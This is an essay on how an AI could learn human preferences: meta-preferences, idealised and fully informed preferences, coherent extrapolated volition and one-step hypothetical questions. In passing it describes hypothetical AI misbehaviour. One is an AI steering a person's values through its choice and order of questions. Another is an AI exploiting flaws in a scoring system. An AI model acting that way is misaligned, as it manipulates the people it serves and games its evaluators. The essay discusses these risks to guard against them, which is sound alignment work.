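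Some unendorsed factors would come from the AI's modelling. A reward function requires her choices to be consistent in ways that human choices often aren't. For instance, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she must also prefer tea to juice. An AI that fits such a function to her behaviour will have to invent explanations for the irregularities, and Armstrong jokes that it might conclude that the position of Venus affects how she feels about cigarettes. She would reject that explanation immediately. Such rejections would mostly correct the AI's theory of her rather than faults in her decisions.

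When preferences at different levels conflict, Armstrong gives priority to the higher level. He recognises that some kind of weighing might be better, because a person may want to procrastinate less but not if that would make her less imaginative. He doesn't see how to do the weighing, so he treats her concern for imagination as a third-level preference that overrides part of her second-level preference against procrastination.

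### Pie and cake

Armstrong uses a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser to show why two levels aren't enough. A waitress offers him apple pie or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back a few minutes later to say there is also cherry. He says that in that case, he'll have the blueberry.

The joke works because the cherry pie shouldn't affect his choice between the other two. Many people would endorse a general rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that nobody picks. This is a meta-preference about how to decide. An AI that adopted the rule on Morgenbesser's behalf would treat his switch as a mistake.

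A dinner guest might take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the slices are 8, 6 and 4 centimetres wide, she takes the 6. If someone else has already taken the 8, she takes the 4, because the 6 is now the largest. Her choice between the 6 and the 4 depends on whether the 8 is on the plate, although she never takes the 8. Morgenbesser's order follows the same pattern, and the rule that corrects his order would also correct her choice.

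Yet most people would call her choice reasonable. On Armstrong's account, they have a meta-meta-preference about when to apply the rule, and it favors her first-level choice. Without that third level, an AI that always prioritizes higher-level preferences would have to override her manners.

Describing the options more fully doesn't remove the need for a third level. "Taking the largest slice" is a different act from "taking a middling slice", even when the slice is the same, so the guest may not have broken the rule. But then Morgenbesser could say that blueberry pie in a restaurant with cherry pie is a different dessert from blueberry pie in a restaurant without it. Someone has to decide that greed makes a relevant difference and cherry pie doesn't, and this decision serves the same purpose as the third level.

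Another way is to write the exception into the rule, so that choices shouldn't depend on unchosen options except where manners are involved. That handles the cake example, but few people would think of the exception before hearing the example. They would be more likely to endorse the simple rule and later find a case where they didn't want it to apply. An AI that learns from people has to expect such revisions, whether or not it treats them as a separate level.

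It seems risky to let higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones. People make first-level choices every day and see the results, but they rarely think about their meta-preferences, and hardly ever about preferences of a still higher order. Armstrong's model therefore gives the most authority to the judgements that people have tested least. He seems aware of a similar danger, because he wants the AI to extrapolate conservatively and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about.

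Steiner's sketch in *New year, new research agenda post* lets higher-order preferences take effect gradually. An AI generates a great many predictive models of the world, each including a claim about what a person values, and scores them by a set of starting rules. Some of the preferences it infers will be about the modelling itself. A smoker, for example, may want anyone who models him to treat his smoking as an addiction rather than a true preference. The AI adjusts its rules slightly to respect such preferences, then runs the process again. A hasty meta-preference would do less damage in one round than under Armstrong's rule, and later rounds might correct it. But Steiner says he hasn't solved how to elicit these higher-order preferences or how to turn them into changes in the rules. If the AI elicits them by asking, its choice of questions can affect which ones people endorse.

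### Whether people judge well in the abstract

Shah had earlier raised a serious doubt about asking people for feedback at higher levels, in the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. The essay describes an AI that improves a question-answering system in stages. At each stage, it asks one existing system which candidates for the next system are safe to consider and another how to score them, then picks at random from the better-scoring candidates. It doesn't always pick the top scorer because that candidate's score may be due to a flaw in the scoring. People can give feedback on the answers, on the standards for judging answers, on the standards for judging those standards, and so on.

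Shah objected that people thinking at a meta level often miss important considerations that would be obvious to them in a particular case. He added that it was hard to judge how serious this problem would be without more concrete examples. The cake example illustrates it fairly well, because the rule about unchosen options looks harmless until someone considers choosing cake at a dinner party.

People may write little when asked to state general rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey question that asked people to write core principles for an AI to follow whatever the task. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent took 13 minutes over the whole survey of about 20 questions. The paper acknowledges that the answers probably reflect what people had recently seen in the media and what came easily to mind. It also treats them as evidence of what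 people find most important when nobody questions them systematically, which seems fair. However, a 40-word answer can't include many exceptions. The survey question doesn't test Shah's objection directly, because that would require comparing people's principles with their judgements of cases.

Demski agreed that the problem was a significant barrier, but replied that his design can use feedback at any level without requiring it at every level. The AI is supposed to carry lessons from one level to another so that, for instance, a warning about manipulation applies to its standards as well as its answers. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* calls this sharing critical because people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, and an AI that remained very uncertain about the higher levels could hardly learn at the lower ones.

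He also pointed out that case-by-case judgement has faults that people can recognise only by stepping back. His example is the story that judges are harsher just before lunch. A hungry judge may see nothing wrong with the sentence he is passing, but he would presumably agree that hunger shouldn't affect it. An AI that learned only from his verdicts would treat his hunger as part of his idea of justice. This seems to me the best of the replies, because it shows that Shah's objection cuts both ways: people overlook some things in the abstract and other things in the particular case.<br>

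## What an idealised preference is

An idealised preference is what a person would want under stated better conditions, such as having fuller information or reflecting for longer. Armstrong wants answers to meta-questions to approximate preferences of this kind. Extrapolation is the procedure that derives them from what the person wants now. An AI can do little with these definitions until someone states the conditions.

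Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, sort the values that designers might try to give an AI into several kinds. Some are psychological, which means designers can specify them by describing people's minds, as with "whatever people want". Others are procedural, such as the winner of a referendum. Idealised preferences, or what people would want if they reasoned properly, belong to both kinds, because specifying them takes a description of the person and a procedure to apply to her. Two designers who agree about everything a person thinks and feels today could therefore still disagree about her idealised preferences.

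### The diamond in the other box

The simplest cases need hardly any procedure. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take A, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants B.

He gives several reasons why handing Fred box A wouldn't really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known one simple fact, he would have asked for B.

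All four explanations favour box B here, but an AI that adopted one of them as its standard might behave very differently elsewhere. It could prevent disappointment by making sure Fred never opened his box, or prevent regret by persuading him afterwards to dislike diamonds. In both cases, he would still have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. This is a good reason to define idealised preferences by what someone would want with better information, rather than by how pleased they will be with what they get.

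### The ideal self as an adviser

Philosophers had already used the same idea in theories of what is good for a person, which they call full-information theories. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper that criticises these theories, summarises their basic claim as being that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the ways her life might go. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her and that her motivations are better when she is fully informed.

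Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with a person, A, whose desires may reflect ignorance or confusion. He then imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no errors in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want himself to seek it were he to find himself in A's actual position.

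Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed Lonnie, knows this, as well as how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as though he did. Another traveller in the same condition, Tad, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and feels better.

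What the ideal self wants for himself can differ from what he wants for the actual self. A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has it all, but he may well want A to find out more. Lonnie, for example, could use a doctor's diagnosis that Lonnie-Plus doesn't need. The philosopher Michael Smith, who also developed a theory of this type, distinguishes between treating the ideal self as an example to follow and treating him as an adviser. Like Railton, he prefers the adviser.

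A man who drinks too much has been invited to a party. An AI could ask him what he would do tonight if he had perfect self-control, and he might truthfully say that he would go and stop after one glass. Or it could ask what a version of him with perfect self-control would want him to do tonight, given how he actually is. The truthful answer to that may be that he should stay at home. If the AI acted on the first answer, it would help him get to the party even though he lacks the self-control that the answer assumed.

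Even the adviser version has a practical difficulty, which Railton discusses in a footnote. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own point of view when he considers what he would want in A's place. Giving someone the knowledge and abilities the theory requires may also alter the desires one hoped to measure. Railton compares this to how ordinary methods of sampling preferences, or even reflecting on them, tend to affect the preferences people express, and the experiments on question order support him. He doesn't think this makes people's interests unreal, but he thinks anyone who measures them needs a theory of how the measurement disturbs them.

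Railton's theory also isn't meant to guarantee that people's idealised preferences are morally good. He accepts that some people may by nature need unappetising things to flourish. An AI that learned a cruel man's fully informed preferences might only have learned how to be cruel more effectively.

### Making principles and judgements fit

Another way to idealise someone's preferences is to remove the conflicts between them. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches when her general principles and her judgements about particular cases agree. To reach it, she revises either the principle or the judgement whenever the two conflict, until nothing seems to need revising.

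The dinner guest from the previous section could do this when she notices that her manners conflict with her rule about unchosen options. She might give up the manners, but she will more likely restrict the rule. Neither has automatic priority, so she doesn't need the third level of preferences that protects her manners in Armstrong's model.

This also partly answers the worry about whether people judge better in the abstract or in particular cases. An AI can show someone a principle she accepts and a case where it gives a result she dislikes, then ask whether she would rather give up the principle or her judgement about the case. But consistency isn't enough. Lonnie's principles might fit with his judgement that he should drink milk, and he would still be dehydrated. Philosophers therefore often include facts and theories about the world in the process, which brings it closer to Railton's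 account. Two people who start from the same conflict can also end up in different equilibria, one by giving up the principle and the other by giving up the judgement.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, combines several kinds of idealisation and applies them to humanity as a whole. He defines it in a long sentence that he calls poetic, then explains each clause.

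The first condition is that we "knew more", as in the example of Fred's diamond. The second is that we "thought faster". Someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see and prefer a simpler method using only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this condition to cover thinking more cleverly as well as for longer.

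Yudkowsky's next condition is that we be "more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, and has made up the justification that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. But Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anybody. If the AI works out what Fred would want with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Full information alone might not have ruled out the murder, since Fred could learn every fact about Steve and hate him just as much.

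Yudkowsky includes the condition that we "had grown up farther together" because people don't develop alone. He wants the extrapolation to include other people's influence on a person, especially where it makes people kinder, rather than predict who she would become if she made all her decisions in a padded cell.

Two more clauses limit what the AI does with the results. It should act where the extrapolation converges, and leave options open where people's future choices are too hard to predict. It should also act where different people's wishes support one another. Yudkowsky counts the strength and consistency of those wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and consistent preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Even ideal advisers may disagree, and *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) treats combining their rankings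 as a separate problem.

The last two clauses are about the procedure. Volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred's should include only the desires he would want included. Whether he wants a certain desire included is a meta-question in the sense of the previous section, and the AI has to answer it before it can work out what his volition recommends. Yudkowsky expects the AI to do this from a model of Fred's mind rather than by talking to him. The final clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the procedure rewrite or even replace itself. If the extrapolation showed that people would not want extrapolated volition used at all, the AI would switch to something else they wanted or shut itself down.

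Designers can't leave everything to people's wishes about the procedure, because they need some procedure to find out what those wishes are. Yudkowsky accepts this. He hopes that a reasonable starting procedure could lead to a better one, but allows that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard.

He also suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain if she didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if she did. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

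### One choice and two ideals

Suppose a woman is offered a better job in another city, but she would have to move away from her elderly mother. She values the job's prestige at 5, her expected enjoyment of the work at 3, and staying near her mother at 6. She thinks of her concern for prestige as a habit she picked up from her competitive classmates, and she wishes she cared less about it.

If an AI idealises her by giving her more information, it finds out that the work is duller than she expects and worth only 2, but she would still take the job. If it instead idealises her by making her more the person she wishes she were, it might give prestige no weight, and then she would stay.

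| What counts | Taking the job | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Her present desires and beliefs | 8 | 6 |
| Her present desires, with full information | 7 | 6 |
| Full information, without the desire for prestige | 2 | 6 |

The two AIs should also ask her different things. The first should describe the work accurately and ask whether she still wants the job. The second should ask whether she wants her liking for prestige to count. If she says it should count a bit, the AI needs to know how much, because she would take the job if prestige were worth more than 4 to her and stay if it were worth less. Both AIs could claim to have approximated her idealised self's answers, and neither would have made a factual mistake about her.

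### Whether the ideal self can speak for the person

An ideal self may be very unlike the actual person. Yudkowsky imagines that we want to know how Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would design an AI. Fred would need years of education, in which he would learn a great deal about the universe and reject many of his society's beliefs. The different Freds who could result would probably design different systems, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those Freds as himself.

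The philosopher David Sobel suggests that an ideal self used to enormous knowledge and ability might see the actual person's life much as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that that person would be better off dead. Railton's requirement that the ideal self, A+, consider what he would want in the position of the actual person, A, is partly a reply to this kind of objection. But Railton's footnote about A+'s difficulty in setting aside his own point of view weakens the reply.

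A fully informed self can also be too similar to the present one. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, is among the main critics of these theories. As Beaulieu explains her argument in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, these theories identify a person with her current motivations, so they can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Suppose a timid woman wants to be brave. If we add information but leave her timidity alone, her ideal self may just advise her on how to avoid danger. Beaulieu replies that the woman's ideals are part of her motivations too, so her informed self would take them into account. That seems right, but it brings back the problem of the job offer, because someone has to decide how much weight to give an ideal against the motives that conflict with it.

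Rosati also discusses a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person would know what all her possible lives would be like to live, and doubts that anybody could occupy it. For example, a woman might become either a nun or a touring musician. To know what it is like to be a contented nun, she would have to care about prayer and solitude as the nun does, and perhaps not miss the applause, but to know what the musician's life is like, she would have to love the applause. If she had both sets of feelings at once, she wouldn't know either life as the person living it does.

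She could perhaps live the two lives in turn, forgetting the first before starting the second. But to compare them, she would have to remember both, and she would do so as a particular person with her own tastes in solitude and applause. She could instead learn about the lives from descriptions, but a description may leave out the part that matters.

This objection is serious for a theory meant to rank every life a person might lead. But an AI working out what someone should drink doesn't need to compare lives. Lonnie needs a few facts about dehydration, and he can easily imagine a glass of water. The objection gets stronger as the choice gets larger, and it probably applies to choices about careers or religion.

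### The order of learning

Two versions of a person can learn the same things and end up wanting different things. Take the woman who has no settled view about admitting foreign reporters. On its own, an argument about treating both countries alike would move her 6 points in favour, and an argument about spying would move her 6 points against. Suppose that whichever argument she hears first makes her suspicious of the other, so that the second moves her only half as far. She then ends up 3 points in favour (6 − 3) if she hears about fairness first, and 3 points against if she hears about spying first. Both versions have heard both arguments, so "fully informed" describes them equally well.

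The claim that an ideal reasoner wouldn't let the order of arguments affect her is fairly convincing for beliefs, because someone who updates by the rules of probability will reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. But there is no comparable rule for what she comes to care about. We could require her to give both arguments their full weight, but then they cancel out and the idealisation gives her no preference.

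Railton knew about the problem. He points out that we often have quite definite ideas about how someone's desires would change if he learned one particular thing, as with Lonnie and the milk. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so we might be able to work out what A+ wants step by step, provided that the order makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, and suggests that a complete set of beliefs might therefore largely determine someone's desires. This is weak evidence, though, because desires may instead shape beliefs. People who want similar lives read similar books and make similar friends, which may lead them to similar beliefs.

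An AI could instead extrapolate someone along many different paths and act only on what the results have in common. This would work well for Lonnie, who would presumably choose water whether he learned about dehydration before or after he learned about milk. In the case of the woman and the reporters, the AI would get two opposite answers and should report that she has no idealised preference. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition has a lot of spread. A vote among her possible selves would produce a decision, but somebody would have to choose which paths to include, and that choice could determine the result.

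### Authority and drift

Even if a person had only one ideal self, we could ask why the actual person should care what that self wants. We trust a witness who saw a car's number plate in daylight more than one who saw it in the dark, because there is a number to get right and light helps people read it. The philosopher David Enoch argues that people who think value depends on our responses can't justify idealisation in this way. If there is no independent fact for the ideal self to get right, it isn't clear why that self's responses should count for more than the actual person's.

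Railton can partly answer this, because he thinks there is something for the ideal self to get right. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings determine that he should drink clear liquids, and they explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. The physics of a uranium sample explains why a fully informed person would assign a certain probability to a certain rate of decay, but her judgement doesn't explain the physics. This is convincing for dehydration, but it is harder to believe that facts about a woman's constitution already determine how she should weigh press freedom against national security.

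His other, more modest answer is that an idealisation carries weight with someone because it addresses doubts she already has. When she wonders whether what she wants is really good for her, she usually suspects that she knows too little or hasn't thought clearly. Finding out whether she would still want it with full information would therefore ease or increase her worry. This answer gives her no reason to defer to changes she wouldn't regard as improvements.

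That suggests extrapolating in small steps and checking that she approves of each one. Armstrong, who distrusts extrapolation, imagines how this could go wrong in his own case. He wants to be more altruistic, so his next version cares about everybody equally. Later versions extend this concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things because the boundary of sentience is blurry, and eventually to objects. Living things destroy objects, so the seventh version wants to get rid of life. Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He doesn't think the seventh version's values are any more acceptable for having developed out of his own, because torture could also get him to accept any values.

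Some of these steps are bad. A blurry boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't imply that a daisy matters as much as a dog, and a cleverer Armstrong ought to notice that. But even an unrealistic example can show that approval may not carry over from one end of the chain to the other. You can trust your friend's judgement, and she can trust her friend's, but you may have no reason to trust a stranger seven friendships away.

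Giving the starting person a veto over the final result would prevent this, but Yudkowsky points out that it might also block moral progress. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. With a veto, they might have preserved their prejudices permanently. Some of the things we would reject in our own extrapolated values might likewise be improvements.

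His partial solution is to give more weight to warnings we can't understand than to instructions we can't understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and simply approve or reject it. The judge would face the same difficulty as the Americans of 1800, since a shocking outcome could be either a disaster or an improvement.

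Yudkowsky recommends a much simpler rule for people who want to help their friends. They shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. People are too unreliable at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. But when an AI learns by asking, the person can correct it, and the AI may be no better than a friend at predicting her distant ideals. It could follow the friend's rule and start with one-step hypotheticals, short questions that make her judge a new case while changing her as little as possible.

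## Short hypothetical questions as a first step towards the ideal

People aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment. Someone explaining a proof to a colleague probably isn't thinking about politics or music, but could recall their preferences about either at once if asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong tries to define preferences of this kind. He compares them to the knowledge of translators, who can't list most of what they know about a language but can use it as soon as they see a sentence to translate.

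A one-step hypothetical is a short question, or some other prompt, that leads a person to imagine a situation and judge it. Armstrong's definition covers what the person would think in response to every such prompt, including the many they will never receive.

### Mental models and judgements

The definition starts with a person's mental model of a situation, *M*. The model contains variables called properties, each with a range of possible values. In Armstrong's example, someone is thinking about four friends, X, Y, Z and A. Six properties, one for each pair of friends, record whether the two are sleeping together, and each is true or false. Another 12 record what each pair's two onlookers believe about it, with the values "sleeping together", "not sleeping together" and "don't know".

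A basic set of states restricts some of the properties and leaves the rest open. For example, the gossip "X is sleeping with Y, but A doesn't realise it and wrongly thinks Y is sleeping with Z" restricts only four of the 18 properties. The model allows 2⁶ × 3¹², or about 34 million, complete combinations of values, and the gossip is true in about 1.9 million of them. A general set of states joins several basic sets together, as in "either X or Z is sleeping with Y". 𝒮 is the collection of all such sets.

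Another function links each set of states to a set of possible worlds. Without it, the AI would know that in the model X is sleeping with Y, but not which real people X and Y are.

The person's judgement is a function

*J*: 𝒮 × 𝒮 → ℝ,

which takes two sets of states and returns a number. A positive number can mean that she prefers the first set and a negative one that she prefers the second. The size of the number shows how strongly she prefers it, though Armstrong admits that strength is difficult to define. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign, so *J*(*S*, *S*′) = −*J*(*S*′, *S*).

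The function is partial, so it needn't give a result for every pair. Let *S* be the gossip above and *S*′ the same situation without A's false belief about Y and Z. Someone who values honesty might have *J*(*S*, *S*′) = −2 but no view about whether X and Y should be together.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong calls such a judgement a partial preference, because it compares situations on a few points and ignores everything else. His earlier definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the world into foreground variables *Y* and background variables *Z*. A partial preference is a judgement that one foreground value, *y*⁺, makes for a better world than another, *y*⁻, whatever the background. When he wonders whether to run or walk home, the foreground might contain his tiredness and how people will look at him, while the GDP of Sweden and the distance to the space probe Voyager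 2 are in the background.

"Whatever the background" has limits, since Armstrong would presumably run if Voyager 2 were about to land on him. He later replaced this definition because, as *Toy model piece #1* explains, it can't express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". One difficulty is that the number of smiles can't always vary while everything else stays the same. For example, ten people can't be smiling if the background includes a population of three.

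Armstrong locates preferences in mental models partly because he and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences. Two people might behave identically in every situation while making different judgements internally. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes to treat those internal judgements as the raw material of a person's preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this is an extra assumption, but it gives the AI something to look for besides behaviour.

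In the comments on that essay, one reader doubted that anyone could find these models in a brain. When a woman thinks about what her brother wants, for example, her brain contains a model of him, including his likes and dislikes, and the AI has to avoid mistaking those for her own. The reader also predicted that most neuroscientists would say their methods weren't good enough and wouldn't be within ten years. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, neuroscience belonged mainly to the "science fiction superpowers" end of his plans. An AI would therefore have to rely largely on what people say and do, and use the definition to decide when that evidence is misleading.

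### From a prompt to a judgement

Let *H*ₜ be the set of short interventions that could reach a person at time *t*. An intervention could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. Each one would lead her to use some model and make some judgement within it. The map *f* records the result, so that for an intervention *h*,

*f*(*h*) = (*M*, *J*).

She doesn't have to say anything, because *f* describes what she would think.

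Some moments are bad for reflection, so Armstrong extends the set to cover a period such as a week. The set then contains every short intervention possible in that week, each treated as if it were the first. The same question asked on Tuesday morning and on Friday night counts as two members of the set, and so do two wordings of one question. Different wordings may bring different models to mind, or different judgements within the same model, so *f* will contain many contradictions. Armstrong leaves these for a later stage, when the AI combines the partial preferences.

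No one could measure *f* directly. Suppose an AI is trying to learn how a woman would respond to each of 1,000 questions if that question were the first she heard that week. Once the AI has asked one, none of the others can be first, so it can observe at most one of the 1,000 responses that week. Survey researchers get round this by asking comparable groups of people different questions, but the AI needs the responses of one particular woman. It could wait a week between questions, but she might remember the earlier ones, and her preferences might change.

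So Armstrong asks the AI only to estimate *f*, and to estimate her preferences from that. It could draw on her past answers, her behaviour and how similar people respond. Predicting her response to a question, unlike asking it, doesn't change her. The AI could estimate how she would answer the questions about foreign reporters in either order without mentioning reporters to her. But where it knows little about her, it will probably assume that she thinks like most people, and if it never asks, it may not find out that she doesn't.

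### Why the question must be short and come first

Armstrong's rule of minimum modification is that the process should change the person as little as possible. He wants reactions close to her "unvarnished initial reaction" because a longer exchange gives the AI more power to change her values instead of reflecting them.

That power can grow quickly as the AI asks more questions. If an AI has 100 short questions and can ask only one, it can put her in at most 100 different situations. If it can ask ten different questions in any order, it has more than 60 billion billion sequences to choose from. Most of these would probably have similar effects, but an AI looking for a sequence that leads to a particular answer would have a much better chance of finding one.

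The rule has an awkward result in the surveys on foreign reporters because it keeps only people's first answers. In 1950, those answers favoured American journalists over communist ones and did not reflect the wish to treat both countries alike.

The AI can recover that wish by asking another short question, such as whether both countries should follow the same rule. This question is also in the set, and many people would presumably say yes. The AI would then have three inconsistent initial reactions and would need a way to weigh them. So an initial reaction isn't necessarily closer to what a person wants than a later one. Armstrong claims only that initial reactions are useful to have, and allows that there may be other ways to limit the AI's influence.

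### Judging something new

The AI could follow minimum modification most easily by asking only about familiar things, but Armstrong also wants it to ask about cases people have never considered. One of his examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe today. Another is an unfamiliar version of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people.

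He describes this as a minimum extrapolation and the "very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The woman who considers the Neanderthals applies the values she already has to a new case, without becoming cleverer or kinder. She stays much closer to her present self than Armstrong would to his after the chain of improvements he imagines.

How close a short hypothetical question comes to the ideal depends on what the question contains. Lonnie, the homesick traveller who doesn't know he is dehydrated, will ask for milk if the AI offers him milk or water. If the AI asks what he would want if he were dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, he will probably choose water. For this choice, that short question serves nearly as well as Railton's fully informed adviser. Some idealisations therefore need only a short question, provided that the AI already knows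 which fact matters.

Other hypotheticals don't fit into a short question. A sentence or two couldn't give a woman a good idea of both life as a nun and life as a touring musician. A longer description might, but the AI would have to choose what to include, and each choice would give it more influence over her answer. Even the answer to the question about Neanderthals depends on whether the AI mentions that they buried their dead or that they might carry unfamiliar diseases.

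A question about a distant situation also reveals only what someone thinks about it now. *Models of preferences in distant situations* distinguishes this from the judgement the person would make in that situation. A rich woman might say that she would still oppose higher taxes if she were poor, and then change her mind when she lost her money. She doesn't hold the second judgement now and may never hold it, and it could depend on how she became poor, so the AI can't simply treat it as her real one. Medical bills, for example, might change her views in a different way from a bad investment. If her present judgement rests on a factual mistake about poverty, the AI can discount it for that reason. Otherwise, the AI has two honest judgements from the same person and no obvious way to choose between them.

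### What a violin is worth

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI trying to find out how much someone would pay for a small violin. It considers what she would say at different times and to different wordings of the question. The prices average about 5.5 and differ between morning, midday and evening, with the fewest prices in the evening. For example, she might offer 4, 4 and 4 in the morning, 6 and 6 at midday, and 9 in the evening.

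| Which prices count | Value of the violin |
|---|---|
| Morning prices only | 4 |
| All six prices equally | 5.5 |
| Each time of day equally | 6.3 |
| Evening price only | 9 |

If a shop is selling the violin for 6, the AI should buy it under either of the last two rules but not the first two. If the price is 7, the AI should buy it only if her evening self decides.

The mean of all six prices isn't neutral, because it depends on how often the AI considered each time of day. With one morning price, two midday prices and three evening prices, the mean would be 7.2 for the same woman. Armstrong suggests giving extra weight to the evening to make up for this. Weighting each time of day equally solves that problem, but it assumes that her preferences at all three times matter equally, and nothing in the prices supports that.

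She might have a view about it. The AI should lean towards 9 if she says she only notices what she enjoys once work is over, and towards 4 if she says she buys things when she is tired and sends them back the next day. Both explanations fit the six prices perfectly, so the AI needs her meta-preference to choose between them.

Armstrong's buyer also reacts to whether the AI describes the violin, accurately, as handmade. If only the evening question included the word, the AI couldn't tell from the six prices whether the word or the time of day raised her offer to 9. If it estimates that she would have offered 7 that evening without the word, then "handmade" added 2. Those 2 should count if she cares about craftsmanship, but perhaps not if the word only gave her a brief pleasant feeling, so the AI again has to know what she thinks of her own reaction.

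Armstrong expects that in practice the AI could ask only one or two real questions, rather than get six prices, before her attitude to the violin changed. But people probably don't invent a new way of valuing things for each object, so the AI could still watch her over a longer period, learn how her offers vary, and apply that pattern to the violin instead of taking her first offer at face value.

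For example, the AI might have learned from her purchases of books and furniture that she offers 1.5 times as much at midday as in the morning, and 2.25 times as much in the evening. If she offers 4 for the violin one morning, it can estimate that she would offer 6 at midday and 9 in the evening. From that single answer, it can estimate her average offer as about 6.3.

This works only if she values violins in the same way as furniture. If her grandfather played the violin, she might offer the same amount at any hour. The AI could ask again in the evening to check, but she might remember her first offer and stay close to it. The AI might do better to use its second question to ask whether her morning or evening judgement should count, because it could use the answer for everything she buys. It should still be careful about when it asks, because she may favour whichever judgement she holds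 at the time. In the morning, for example, she may think her evening self is extravagant.

### Whether the question creates the answer

A reader called Avturchin asked Armstrong whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they later stick to. Someone could give a random answer about the Neanderthals and then justify it afterwards. Armstrong replied that he expected "a bit of both". He thinks people's answers to new questions will contradict each other more often than their answers to ordinary ones, but won't be completely random. The pattern of contradictions would also be informative.

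Suppose the AI estimates the woman's responses to 100 versions of the question about Neanderthals. If she would favour rights in 95 of them, she is close to having a settled view, even though she has never thought about it. Suppose instead that she would favour rights only in the 50 versions that mention language. Then she has no settled view about Neanderthals, but the AI has learned that language matters to her when she decides who has rights, which it couldn't have learned from a single yes or no. These numbers depend on which versions the AI considers, however. If it added 100 more that didn't mention language, she would favour rights in only 50 of 200 and would seem to oppose rights for Neanderthals.

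Armstrong dismissed the worry about later rationalisation because the AI wouldn't carry out all these interventions. This is a good defence of the definition, since a person can't rationalise an answer to a question she never heard. But it doesn't cover the one or two questions the AI does ask, or the data behind the AI's estimates. Much of that data would come from people who had answered real questions and may have talked themselves into their answers.

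Kanwal and Tran raise a more basic difficulty for any attempt to capture preferences at one moment. They argue that people's preferences keep developing as they interact with AI systems, and that alignment should be about how those preferences develop rather than about satisfying a fixed target. On this view, it isn't clear why a woman's first reactions in a particular week should have special authority. A record of them could still be useful if she later wonders whether an AI has changed her for the worse, because it would show what she thought before the AI started asking her questions.

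### First answers and later ones

Armstrong describes answers after the first one or two as tainted. A commenter on the violin example, tailcalled, asked whether he had this backwards, because people's opinions usually improve when they think about a subject longer.

Both can be right, depending on what happens between the answers. Suppose the woman offers 4 for the violin, then looks up what similar violins cost, remembers how much she used to enjoy playing, and offers 8 the next day. Her second offer seems better, and an AI that kept only the first would ignore her careful thought. But if she raises her offer to 8 because the AI's next question mentioned a neighbour who paid 12, the first offer is probably the better guide.

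The rule of minimum modification excludes both of the later offers because it limits the number of prompts, whatever their effect on her. That is a reasonable precaution if the AI can't tell good influences from bad ones, or if nobody trusts it to try. But it also means the AI learns nothing from reflection that takes longer than a moment, although a person's idealised preferences are supposed to be the ones they would still hold after such reflection. The AI could keep the later answers as well, note what she had read and heard in between, and ask her which answers she stands by.

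### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

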